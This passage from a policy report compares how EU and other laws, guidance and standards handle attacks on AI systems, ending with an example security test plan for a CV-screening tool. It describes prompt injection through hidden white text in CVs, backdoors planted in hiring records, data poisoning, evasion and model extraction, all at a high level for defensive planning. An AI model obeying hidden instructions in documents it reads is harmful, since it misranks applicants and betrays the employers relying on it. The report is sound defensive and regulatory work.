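A Common Criteria evaluation checks a product against its security target, a document that describes the threats the product is supposed to withstand and the functions that protect it. The crossing camera could therefore get a certificate for its encryption and protected memory without anyone showing it a printed pattern. That certificate would be accurate, but it would give no presumption of conformity on evasion. A maker could in principle add adversarial examples to the security target, but the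 evaluators would need an accepted way of testing for them.

New schemes may arrive faster. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would set a default of 12 months for developing a scheme, as Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* reports. This would help with AI only if the Commission requested a scheme that covers it.

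### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices cannot use Article 12 of the CRA, because the CRA excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation or its counterpart for laboratory tests. The Medical Device Regulation has its own security rules in Annex I. Manufacturers must develop software in line with the state of the art, taking information security into account, and must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended.

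These rules clearly cover breaking into an insulin pump, but they fit altering an X-ray much less well. If a clinic manipulates images to support false insurance claims and submits them through the normal upload page, nobody has gained unauthorised access to the AI system that reads them. The regulation's general duty to reduce risks as far as possible may still apply where the manipulation could harm a patient, but that depends on what the manufacturer should have foreseen.

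Article 15's list of attacks therefore adds a good deal for medical AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the AI Act's requirements will apply in addition to the medical device rules. The Commission's power under Article 2(13) to limit overlapping requirements should not change this for adversarial examples, since a duty to prevent unauthorised access protects against them less than Article 15 does.

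### Machinery

The EU has chosen the opposite approach for machinery. Before the July 2026 amendments, a factory robot with a high-risk AI component would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, so sector rules govern such robots. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to them directly, and these do not include Articles 15 and 42.

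The Machinery Regulation is more explicit about deliberate interference than the medical device rules. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences where appropriate, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. Putting a sticker on a factory floor to steer a mobile robot towards workers is such an attempt, even though it leaves the robot's data intact.

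The regulation names no AI-specific attack, so its coverage is partial. It is fairly strong for evasion but weaker for poisoning, because training data may not count as data critical to the machine's safety. Stealing the robot's model creates no hazard in itself and probably falls outside these sections.

Connected machines must also comply with the CRA, but doing so does not automatically satisfy the Machinery Regulation. A CRA recital states only that meeting the CRA's requirements "could facilitate" compliance with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of that regulation, and that the manufacturer has to demonstrate the connection.

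Article 15's list of attacks may still return to machinery law. By 2 August 2028, the Machinery Regulation is due to apply new requirements, which the Commission must add to reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. This is a firmer instruction than the one for civil aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain rules. But "reflect" leaves the Commission discretion. It could copy the list, or require only that cybersecurity be appropriate, in which case an authority would again have to argue from a general obligation.

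Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to conform to the machinery rules on such AI. The current draft of the AI cybersecurity standard suggests that the finished version will contain measures against poisoning and evasion. If it does, robot makers may end up applying those measures even if the Machinery Regulation never names the attacks.

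## How do binding laws outside the EU treat attacks on AI?

Laws outside the EU mostly require AI systems to be safe or secure in general terms, while non-binding guidance names the specific attacks. South Korea and Vietnam have both passed general AI laws, but neither includes a list of attacks like the one in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. California names one kind of attack, tampering with or stealing a model's parameters, in a rule about reporting incidents. Colorado has replaced its AI Act with a narrower law that does not apply until January 2027. In the United States, a statute sets a general cybersecurity duty for medical devices, and draft guidance names poisoning and evasion.

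### South Korea: more detail, less force

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. The Act's main duties concern "high-impact AI". CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines this as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields, including medical devices, traffic systems, and job and loan assessments. A CV-screening tool and a camera that controls a pedestrian crossing would probably both qualify.

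Article 34 requires businesses that offer such systems to ensure that the systems are safe and reliable. They must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and document what they have done. The decree requires them to publish the main points and keep the evidence for five years. Neither Article 34 nor the decree's provision mentions attacks.

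The general duty probably still covers some of these attacks. If a printed pattern makes the crossing camera miss pedestrians, the harm is the kind the Act addresses, and a CV tool that any applicant can manipulate with a hidden sentence is not reliable. The Act does not settle whether the duty extends to deliberate acts by outsiders, but the ministry in charge evidently thinks it does, since its guidance treats data poisoning as a risk to manage. The duty therefore partly covers poisoning and evasion, but it covers theft of a company's model only if the thief can use the copy to endanger people. For training data that contains personal information, South Korea's privacy law adds a duty to protect against leaks, theft and alteration, much like the GDPR's.

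The attacks appear by name only in the guidance. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on the duties of high-impact AI businesses, asks developers to analyse risks that arise from the nature of AI, such as data poisoning, invented answers and missing explanations. It also refers them to a Korean development guide with more specific questions, including whether they have prepared defences against attacks on their data, and whether they have worked out when someone could attack the model and how they would respond.

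A developer could ignore these questions without breaking the law. The guideline states that it has no legal force, and even then it asks developers only to "make an effort" to analyse data poisoning. A ministry notice, which sits between the decree and the guideline, requires a risk management policy and people responsible for it, but Article 34 only allows the minister to recommend that businesses follow the notice's detailed measures. The rules become more detailed but less binding from the Act down to the guideline, and only the guideline mentions the attacks.

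The ministry used the EU's AI Act as one of its models but did not carry over the Act's list of attacks. The guideline's comparison of the two systems lists Article 15 as a provision on measuring accuracy and robustness and ensuring resilience, without mentioning cybersecurity or any attack.

The guideline is more practical about models that anyone can download. Because the business cannot inspect how someone else trained the model, the ministry advises it to start with published weaknesses, such as known jailbreaks, and then to test the model's responses to many inputs. If the business finds a problem, it can add filters or train the model further. This is sensible advice against prompt injection, but it would do little against a backdoor because a tester is unlikely to guess the trigger.

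Under the decree, a company that offers a service based on a finished system, without significantly changing its function, counts as having taken whichever of the first three measures the developer took. The company may ask the developer for the documents it needs, and the developer must make an effort to cooperate, which is a weaker requirement than the written agreement under the EU Act. If the developer overlooked poisoning, the company has little legal reason to raise it. A company that builds a high-impact system around a general-purpose model counts as a developer itself and cannot rely on the model developer's measures in this way.

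### South Korea's rules for the largest models

Article 32 applies to a model or system only if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), an industry group's comments on a draft notice under this article, explains that the AI must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. If the AI meets these conditions, the business must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister.

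The draft notice, which was still open for comment in August 2026, defines an incident by its consequences. An attack would count if it made the AI fail and so caused actual harm to someone's safety or rights, or if it seriously endangered the public. The business would have to report within 24 hours of learning of the incident, describe its first response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause and its plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days. After a poisoning attack, an investigator may need more than 15 days just to find the planted records.

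BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants the ministry to wait until it has finished reviewing the Act. One of its objections is that a company whose further training pushes an existing model over the threshold would take on the full set of duties, including for the original training. The company may have no access to the original data, so it could not check them for poisoning, while the original developer might have no duties under Article 32. BSA proposes limiting the company's responsibility to its own changes. That would be fairer to the company, but if the original model stayed below the threshold, nobody would have a duty under Article 32 to look for poisoning in its training data.

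BSA also argues that companies should be able to use their existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, because these already cover many vulnerabilities and malicious uses. That is reasonable if the procedures cover more than break-ins. A security team that only looks for unauthorised logins will not notice when someone changes a model's behaviour with text on a public website.

Enforcement has begun leniently. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and suspend fines temporarily. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026) describes two further, more specific ministry guidelines from July, one on security threats to AI and the other on running red teams, which attack a system to find its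 weaknesses. The ministry issued them because conventional security frameworks were not handling such threats well.

### Vietnam: a conformity assessment without a list of attacks

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU model because high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment. Article 12 is broad enough to cover many attacks. It makes developers, providers, deployers and users all responsible for "ensuring safety, security, and reliability", according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news site.

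It is less clear whether the assessment has to cover attacks. Under Article 13, the assessor verifies that a system meets the requirements of Article 14. These include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, but there is no separate cybersecurity requirement. Article 14 does refer back to Article 12, but only to its "incident handling obligations". A provider could therefore argue that the assessor should check how the provider would respond to an attack, not how well the system would withstand one.

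An assessor would do better to rely on the risk management duty. Decree 142 implements the law and took effect on 1 May. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, it requires providers to identify risks to "human rights, safety, security or public interests" and take measures against them. An attack on a high-risk system is a risk to security on any ordinary reading, so the decree at least partly covers poisoning and evasion. It also requires training data to be suitable, representative and of good quality. As in the EU, a provider could meet that requirement and still miss planted records that are accurate.

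The more specific security duties fall on parties other than providers. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on AI including cybersecurity requirements enters into force* (2026) reports that the decree's cybersecurity rules bind organisations that manage or use AI infrastructure. The law makes deployers responsible for keeping data confidential while they use a high-risk system. Under the other English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025), users of such systems must refrain from "intervening illegally to change system features". This ban lets the state punish some attackers, but it does not require providers to test anything.

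The prime minister's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries, of which 31 concern transport and none seems to concern recruitment. The list includes traffic management systems, so the crossing camera may well be on it, but the CV tool apparently is not. For each entry, the list specifies whether an outside body must certify the system or the provider may assess it itself.

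The deadlines for this work have not yet passed. Systems already in operation on 15 August have until 1 March 2027, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems that start operating in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) noted that guidance on assessment methods was still to come. Without that guidance, two assessors could reasonably test the same camera against quite different attacks, or against none.

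The rules on access to information make the authorities more likely to see poisoned data after an incident than before one. Before a medium- or high-risk system goes into use, the provider must prepare a file on its risk classification and notify the ministry of the result, but it generally does not have to disclose raw training data or model parameters. After an incident, Article 28 requires the provider to give inspectors the training data they need to find the cause.

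### California and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful models. According to BSA's summary, the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

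This part of the definition comes closer to naming an attack than anything in the Korean or Vietnamese laws, since breaking in and rewriting a model's parameters is a form of model poisoning. It does not cover ordinary data poisoning, because someone who plants misleading text on websites for a crawler to collect never gains access to the parameters. It also does not cover evasion or prompt injection. These attacks would have to qualify through another part of the definition, for example because they led to a catastrophe.

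The incident rule also depends on harm, so stealing a model does not trigger this part of the definition if the thief has not yet harmed anyone with it. The rule requires developers to report incidents but not to protect their models, although knowing they will have to explain a theft to the state gives them a reason to guard against one.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, a duty that might have covered some foreseeable attacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*,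 it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping.

Colorado's new law will require an employer to tell applicants certain things about its CV tool, but it does not seem to require anyone to stop other applicants from manipulating the tool. The records might help reconstruct an attack afterwards. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. LawFuel reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law.

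### American medical devices

In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", roughly, medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. To sell one, a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its processes give reasonable assurance of the device's cybersecurity, but the statute does not name any attacks on AI.

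In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address seven risks: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Prompt injection is not on the list. Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen by accident, but the concern is that an attacker might cause or use them. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* refers to the "exploitation" of overfitting and the "manipulation" of bias.

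The draft is labelled "Not for Implementation", and the FDA does not seem to have issued a final version. Even a final version would not be binding. Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's position that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Hogan Lovells also points to AAMI CR515:2025, a medical technology association's more detailed publication, which distinguishes 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning. That publication is also not legally binding.

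The FDA could refuse a device if its manufacturer had not given reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, but not merely because the manufacturer had ignored the draft guidance. Still, a reviewer who has read the draft is likely to ask what the manufacturer did about altered images. The manufacturer may choose how to answer, for instance by explaining that a radiologist reads every scan independently. But it has to answer before the agency decides whether to allow the device onto the market, when few manufacturers will want to argue about whether guidance is binding.

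Section 524B covers only cyber devices, and the guidance cannot extend it to others. An AI program on a hospital computer that cannot connect to the internet may not be a cyber device, yet an altered X-ray can fool it just as easily. The FDA would then have to raise the problem in its general review of whether the device is safe and effective. For cyber devices, though, section 524B already applies, whereas the EU Act's list will not apply to medical AI until August 2028.

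### Guides in China and Japan, and a treaty

East Asia is also producing more guidance on attacks. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and standards and guides supply much of the technical detail. *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on the secure use of AI from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, went out for comment in January. State institutes, large banks, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped draft it. Since the companies involved will have to secure these systems, the advice should be practical, though perhaps not very demanding.

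In March, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a guideline on technical measures for AI security. An appendix on language models advises developers to train their models to resist malicious instructions. It advises providers to write system prompts for the same purpose and to check inputs, outputs and any outside documents the model refers to. These measures directly address prompt injection, which the older EU list does not name.

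The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it does not seem to be in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states, and the Council of Europe explains that it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. A month later, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, still gave no date of entry into force for the EU. Even if the treaty were in force, a company's duties would depend mostly on the laws passed by its parties, which are states and the EU.

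### The laws compared

| Law | Who is bound | Relevant words | Coverage of attacks | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 (in force) | Businesses offering high-impact AI | "safety and reliability" | Partial: general duty; guidance names data poisoning | The business itself; the ministry can step in later |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 (in force; detailed notice in draft in August 2026) | Businesses responsible for the largest AI models or systems | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Partial: only attacks with broad and serious effects | The business, which reports to the minister |
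| Vietnam, Law on AI and Decree 142 (in force; first assessments due March 2027) | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk AI | "safety, security, and reliability" | Partial: general duty | A certification body or the provider, depending on the system |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of the most powerful models | Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, parameters | Partial: the incident rule names this attack but requires only a report | The state, after a report |
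| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | "materially influence" | Apparently none | The attorney general, once the court allows it |
| United States, section 524B (in force) | Manufacturers of cyber devices | Reasonable assurance of cybersecurity | Partial: general duty; draft guidance names poisoning and evasion | The FDA, before sale |

These laws can treat the same product very differently. Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool in all these places, and applicants discover that adding a line of white text to their CVs gets them an interview. In South Korea, the company probably has a duty to prevent this, but no outside body will have checked the tool before sale. In Vietnam, the tool does not appear to be high-risk, so it needs no conformity assessment, although the general duty in Article 12 still applies. In Colorado, the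 company will have paperwork to complete from January. California's incident rule applies only if the company develops one of the most powerful models and the consequences are far more serious.

### What follows from leaving the names to guidance

To fine a company, an authority has to show that the company breached the general duty. Ignoring guidance is not enough, but guidance makes a breach easier to show. Once the Korean ministry has listed data poisoning as a risk that developers should analyse, a developer can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The defences a guide recommends are also decent evidence of what was reasonable, at least if they existed when the company built the system.

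How much this helps depends on who reviews the product before sale. The FDA's list matters in practice because the agency decides whether the device may be sold. The Korean guideline contains similar questions, but the business answers them itself and, while fines are suspended, risks little by answering carelessly. In Vietnam, an independent assessor examines systems that need outside certification, but neither the law nor the decree specifically requires the assessor to look for attacks.

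Guidance can be issued faster than legislation. South Korea issued two new guidelines on AI security within six months of its Act taking effect, and Japan's guidance covers prompt injection, while the EU amended its Act in July 2026 without changing the list of attacks. But the FDA published its draft guidance almost two years ago, and manufacturers still cannot treat the seven risks as the agency's settled view. An agency can also usually withdraw guidance more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so companies may hesitate to invest much in following it.

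A government can avoid some of this trade-off by naming attacks in binding secondary rules. South Korea and Vietnam could do so without amending their statutes. Article 34 of the Korean Act requires businesses to take certain measures, plus any others that a national committee decides are necessary for safety and reliability. The committee could add defences against poisoning and evasion, which would be mandatory, unlike the measures in the ministry's notice. In Vietnam, Article 13 requires the assessment to follow the law on technical standards and regulations wherever these exist for AI. If the government issued a technical regulation that listed attacks, the certification body would have to check for them, and officials could revise the list as new attacks appeared.

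## How can a taxonomy of attacks decide what gets tested?

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into classes and can turn a duty such as "appropriate cybersecurity" into a test plan. For each class, the provider or assessor tests the system, relies on other evidence or writes down why the attack does not apply. The plan's quality depends on the taxonomy and the reasons given, but anyone can see what is missing from the plan. Without a taxonomy, people tend to test the attacks they already know.

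### How the main taxonomies sort attacks

The NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues first divides AI systems into predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, for instance by marking an email as spam, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then groups attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge.

An attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it give wrong results or get private information out of it. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the limits on what a system will produce. Prompt injection appears under all four goals. So even if a test shows that a hidden instruction cannot change a candidate's score, such an instruction might still stall the system or leak another candidate's data.

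The attacker's abilities are the most useful part of a taxonomy for planning tests, because they show who could carry out an attack. Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive AI, including control over some of the training data, control over inputs and the ability to send queries. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker needs control over training data to plant the trigger and control over inputs to use it later. Control over labels also matters. An attacker who breaks into an employer's archive can add fake applications and mark them as successful. If the attacker can only send the employer fake applications, they control the text but not the hiring decision, and need a subtler attack.

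In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and uses the system as any customer would. In a grey-box attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Black-box tests are closer to what most attackers can do, and white-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case.

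Every class has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Codes are useful because researchers name attacks inconsistently. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found one well-known jailbreaking method under 29 names in 376 papers. A test plan should also include the edition of the classification it uses, because in June 2025 NIST reported an error on one page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues and deferred the correction to a future update.

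The index's division into predictive and generative AI can mislead a tester, because the predictive half has no entry for prompt injection and the generative half has none for evasion. A CV-screening tool built on a language model uses generative technology for a predictive task, so its provider needs to consult both halves.

MITRE ATLAS starts from techniques that attackers have used. The vendor Standard Intelligence describes it as a matrix of real-world techniques, similar to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. A technique's inclusion in ATLAS is good evidence that the attack is feasible, but its absence proves little, because victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it.

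The newest of these taxonomies is ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI. It came out on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards body. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on the consequences, detection and mitigation of each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* page. An annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, which should help a provider find the attacks relevant to, for example, its training data. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so an assessor cannot pass or fail a product against it. ISO27001security also notes that the standard largely disregards threats from insiders.

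### What the draft European standard adds

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, matters more for the AI Act because the committee wrote it to support Article 15(5). DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the full draft from €149.80, but the free sample contains only the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and a table of contents. Readers of the sample can therefore see only the titles of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements. The titles show the order of the work but not how demanding it is.

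According to the titles, a provider begins with the system's context, its assets and the conditions in which people will use it. It then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. Finally, it chooses measures, tests them and documents the work.

For a CV-screening tool, the relevant circumstance might be that anyone can upload a file. The vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content, and the threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The risk is that better candidates lose interviews. One measure could be to strip out invisible text, which the provider could test by submitting CVs that contain some.

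This order makes the provider examine its own system before it considers well-known attacks. But a vulnerability that it overlooks early could be missed in every later step. The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each end with a subclause on links to the other, which suggests that the provider has to check in both directions. A binding annex to the standard lists AI-specific assets, so providers do not have to draw up that list from scratch.

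Clause 10 turns the last subparagraph of Article 15(5) into a grid. Each of the Act's five entries, from data poisoning to model flaws, gets a subclause for each of the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". A provider that filled in the 25 boxes would quickly notice if it had, for example, no way to respond to a poisoned model. CEN-CENELEC also define "control", the vaguest of the verbs, as limiting, containing or managing an attack's consequences over time, by technical or organisational means.

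Some boxes will not have a good answer. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is realistic because some defences do not exist for some models, but a provider could use it to excuse leaving a box empty. Preventing that depends largely on how closely an assessor reads the justification.

Generative AI has its own clause, 10.6, outside the grid. Judging by the table of contents, that clause is about one page long and has no subclauses for the five kinds of measure, while each of the five listed classes gets roughly two or three pages. If a provider builds a CV tool on a language model, it may therefore find less guidance on the attack it is most likely to face than on any other.

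The definitions partly make up for this. CEN-CENELEC define direct and indirect prompt injection as attempts to influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". That wording avoids the question of whether a model that obeys a hidden instruction has made a "mistake", the word the Act uses. Their definition of data poisoning includes manipulating data used "during inference or retrieval processes", which covers a false guideline in a medical assistant's database. Confidentiality attacks include extracting a system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to a model.

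The definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the Act's because it requires a "small perturbation" from a typical or expected input. It might not cover the cropped and masked images that got past a commercial phishing detector. A provider should therefore plan its tests around the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

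Wide definitions also overlap. The draft counts user inputs as inference data, so a doctored CV could be data poisoning, evasion and indirect prompt injection at once. The overlap is harmless if someone tests the attack, but a provider could use one test to claim coverage of all three categories. It is safer to list each attack under one category in the plan and refer to that entry from the other categories.

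The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk is more troubling. It refers to "loss or disruption", with a note about harm "to an organization", whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. The draft also quotes the Act's definition of risk and mentions harm to people in its introduction. But a provider that ranked attacks by its own losses would put theft of its model near the top and unfair treatment of applicants near the bottom.

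No result seems to be public from the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft. In Germany, DIN accepted comments until 15 July 2026. A listing from mid-November still showed CEN-CENELEC's document as a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* record gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

The first edition may not reflect the comments, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary shortcut that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if it passes its enquiry, leaving comments for the next version. If this draft takes the shortcut, a thin clause on generative AI would stay thin until then. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to harmonised status, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard could gain that status in spring 2027, well before Article 15 applies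 to recruitment tools in December.

### From a taxonomy to a test plan

A provider does not have to wait for the standard to plan its tests. It can work through any of these taxonomies in six steps:

1. List the assets worth attacking and every point where people can put something into the system or get something out of it.
2. Go through the taxonomy and strike out the attacks that the system's design makes impossible, with a reason for each.
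3. Rank the remaining attacks by how much harm they could do and how feasible they are.
4. Decide what the attacker knows and how much time, money and access the attacker has.
5. Assign a test to each attack, or other evidence if no test would settle the matter.
6. Record what nobody tested, and why.

The second step carries the greatest risk of error, because an attack dropped here gets no further attention. An attack should count as "impossible" only if nobody could have the access it needs, not because it seems unlikely. In the safety argument for the driverless train's track detector, adversarial examples were set aside because they were judged unlikely. Under this procedure, they would rank lower for that reason but stay on the list.

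Some published rules help decide what to test. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect prompt injections by nine features, each with two options, and identifies system properties that rule some options out. For instance, if an agent retains nothing between tasks, an injection cannot change its memory. An assessor can check whether a system has the property that such a rule depends on.

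Rules based on the type of model are less reliable. The AI Exchange, a public guide to AI security from the non-profit OWASP, has similar if-then rules. It is influential. Slides by van der Veer of the consultancy Software Improvement Group state that the European standards committee adopted its content verbatim. An older version of the guide told readers with a generative model to ignore evasion. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but a provider that followed the rule for a CV-ranking tool would never test whether rewording a CV changes its ranking. Exclusions should therefore depend on what the system does rather than on the type of model it uses.

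More than one person should decide which attacks to exclude from testing. When Schnitzer and colleagues classified the AI Act's requirements, four people worked independently, stated how confident they were and settled ties together. A provider could review its exclusions the same way and keep any attack its engineers disagree about on the test list. It also has to revisit the list when the product changes, for example when an assistant that could only read emails becomes able to send them.

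Taxonomies help less with the ranking. Vassilev and colleagues expressly make no recommendations on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. Taxonomies do help with judging feasibility, since an attack that requires only an ordinary upload is open to far more people than one that requires control of the training data. Cost matters too, and Katie Paxton-Fear's cheap experiment makes it hard for a provider to dismiss model poisoning as something only governments can afford.

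How much the test assumes an attacker knows should depend on what outsiders can find out. A provider may want to assume less, because the product will then do better. If a CV tool uses an open-weight model, an applicant with some skill can download that model and practise on it, even without access to the provider's version. A black-box test alone would then be too easy. The attacker's budget should also specify a number of attempts, because an attack that fails ten times may succeed on the thousandth. A claim that a system is "resistant to prompt injection" means little unless the reader knows how many times the tester tried.

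No one can test every variant of an attack, so the tester has to choose examples from each class. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) implemented twelve jailbreak attacks, chosen to represent the categories of a taxonomy, and assumed an attacker who controls only the prompt. They list what they did not test, including agents, multi-turn conversations, images, system prompt extraction and data poisoning. They also report leaving one of the twelve attacks out of the results because their evaluation method could not handle it.

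A provider should be equally frank about which attacks it has not tested. A record of these shows assessors where to look and customers what they cannot rely on. If an attack later succeeds, a provider that gave a sensible reason for not testing it is in a better position than one that never mentioned the attack in its file. This should ease a provider's fear that an authority will use the record against it.

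### An example: a CV-screening system

We assume here that the CV tool discussed earlier uses an open-weight model and extracts text from scanned documents as well as ordinary files. The model compares this text with a job profile from a database that employers fill in, and recruiters see a ranked list with scores. The tool keeps no memory between applications, has no access to the web and cannot send messages.

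The assets are the ranking, past applicants' data, the model and the system's response time. Applicants can reach the system through their files, employers through job profiles and past records, recruiters through the screen, and the base model's maker through the download. The provider's staff can reach nearly everything.

The tool has no memory to poison, and an injected instruction cannot make it send emails, so the provider can take those two attacks off the list. Instructions hidden in images should stay on it. The model reads only text, but the tool converts scanned documents into text, so an instruction in a picture could still reach the model.

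The table shows a possible plan for the rest. The number after each attack is the last three digits of its NIST code, and the budgets are only examples.

| Attack | Attacker and entry point | Priority and reason | Knowledge and budget to assume | Test or other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection (015) | Applicant, through the CV | Highest: costs nothing and changes who gets an interview | Tips from the internet; 50 attempts per job | Complete CVs with visible and hidden instructions, in every accepted file format |
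| Evasion by wording (022, 025) | Applicant, through the CV | High: easy, though hard to separate from ordinary self-promotion | A copy of the base model; a week of computing time | Pairs of CVs with the same qualifications but different wording |
| Backdoor (023) | Someone who alters an employer's past records | High: hard to notice and affects many later applicants | Control of one employer's records, including hiring outcomes | Records of where the data came from; trial training on deliberately poisoned data |
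| Model poisoning (051) | Maker of the base model, or someone who tampers with it | Medium: serious, but a general attacker may not target recruitment | Full control of the base model | Proof of the model's origin; supplier's documentation; a limited search for triggers |
| False job profile (closest code: 015) | Anyone with an employer's login | Medium: affects one employer at a time | Knowledge of how the tool uses profiles | Altered profiles; access rules and logs |
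| Extraction of training data (033, 038) | Recruiter, through repeated queries | Medium: exposes past applicants, but requires an account | An account; 10,000 queries | Queries about people whose records were or were not in the training data |
| Model extraction (031) | Recruiter, through repeated queries | Low: mainly the provider's loss, though a copy helps with evasion | An account; 100,000 queries | Query limits and logs |
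| Overload (014) | Applicant, through a very long file | Low: recruitment can usually wait a few hours | Ten files an hour | Time and cost per file, with a cut-off |

The order would differ for other products. Overload attacks would come near the top for a system that ranks emergency calls, and extraction attacks would come near the top for a system trained on a cancer clinic's files.

Several rows use documents as well as tests, or instead of them. Only trial training or the provider's records can reveal much about a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know. Extracting the model would take a tester a lot of effort, and applicants would learn little about their own risk from it, so limits on queries may be enough.

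The record of untested attacks might include CVs in Polish, instructions that take effect only for certain jobs, and an instruction split between a CV and a covering letter so that each half looks harmless. The last would take little effort to test, and once it is on the record, the provider may find it easier to run the test than to explain why it did not. A dishonest engineer at the provider also belongs in the plan, though testers would not think of one if they relied on a taxonomy that concentrates on outsiders.

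### Why running a public benchmark is not enough

Two audits from 2026 suggest that a provider would miss a lot if it skipped most of this work and ran a benchmark instead. A benchmark is a ready-made set of test cases that lets people compare systems.

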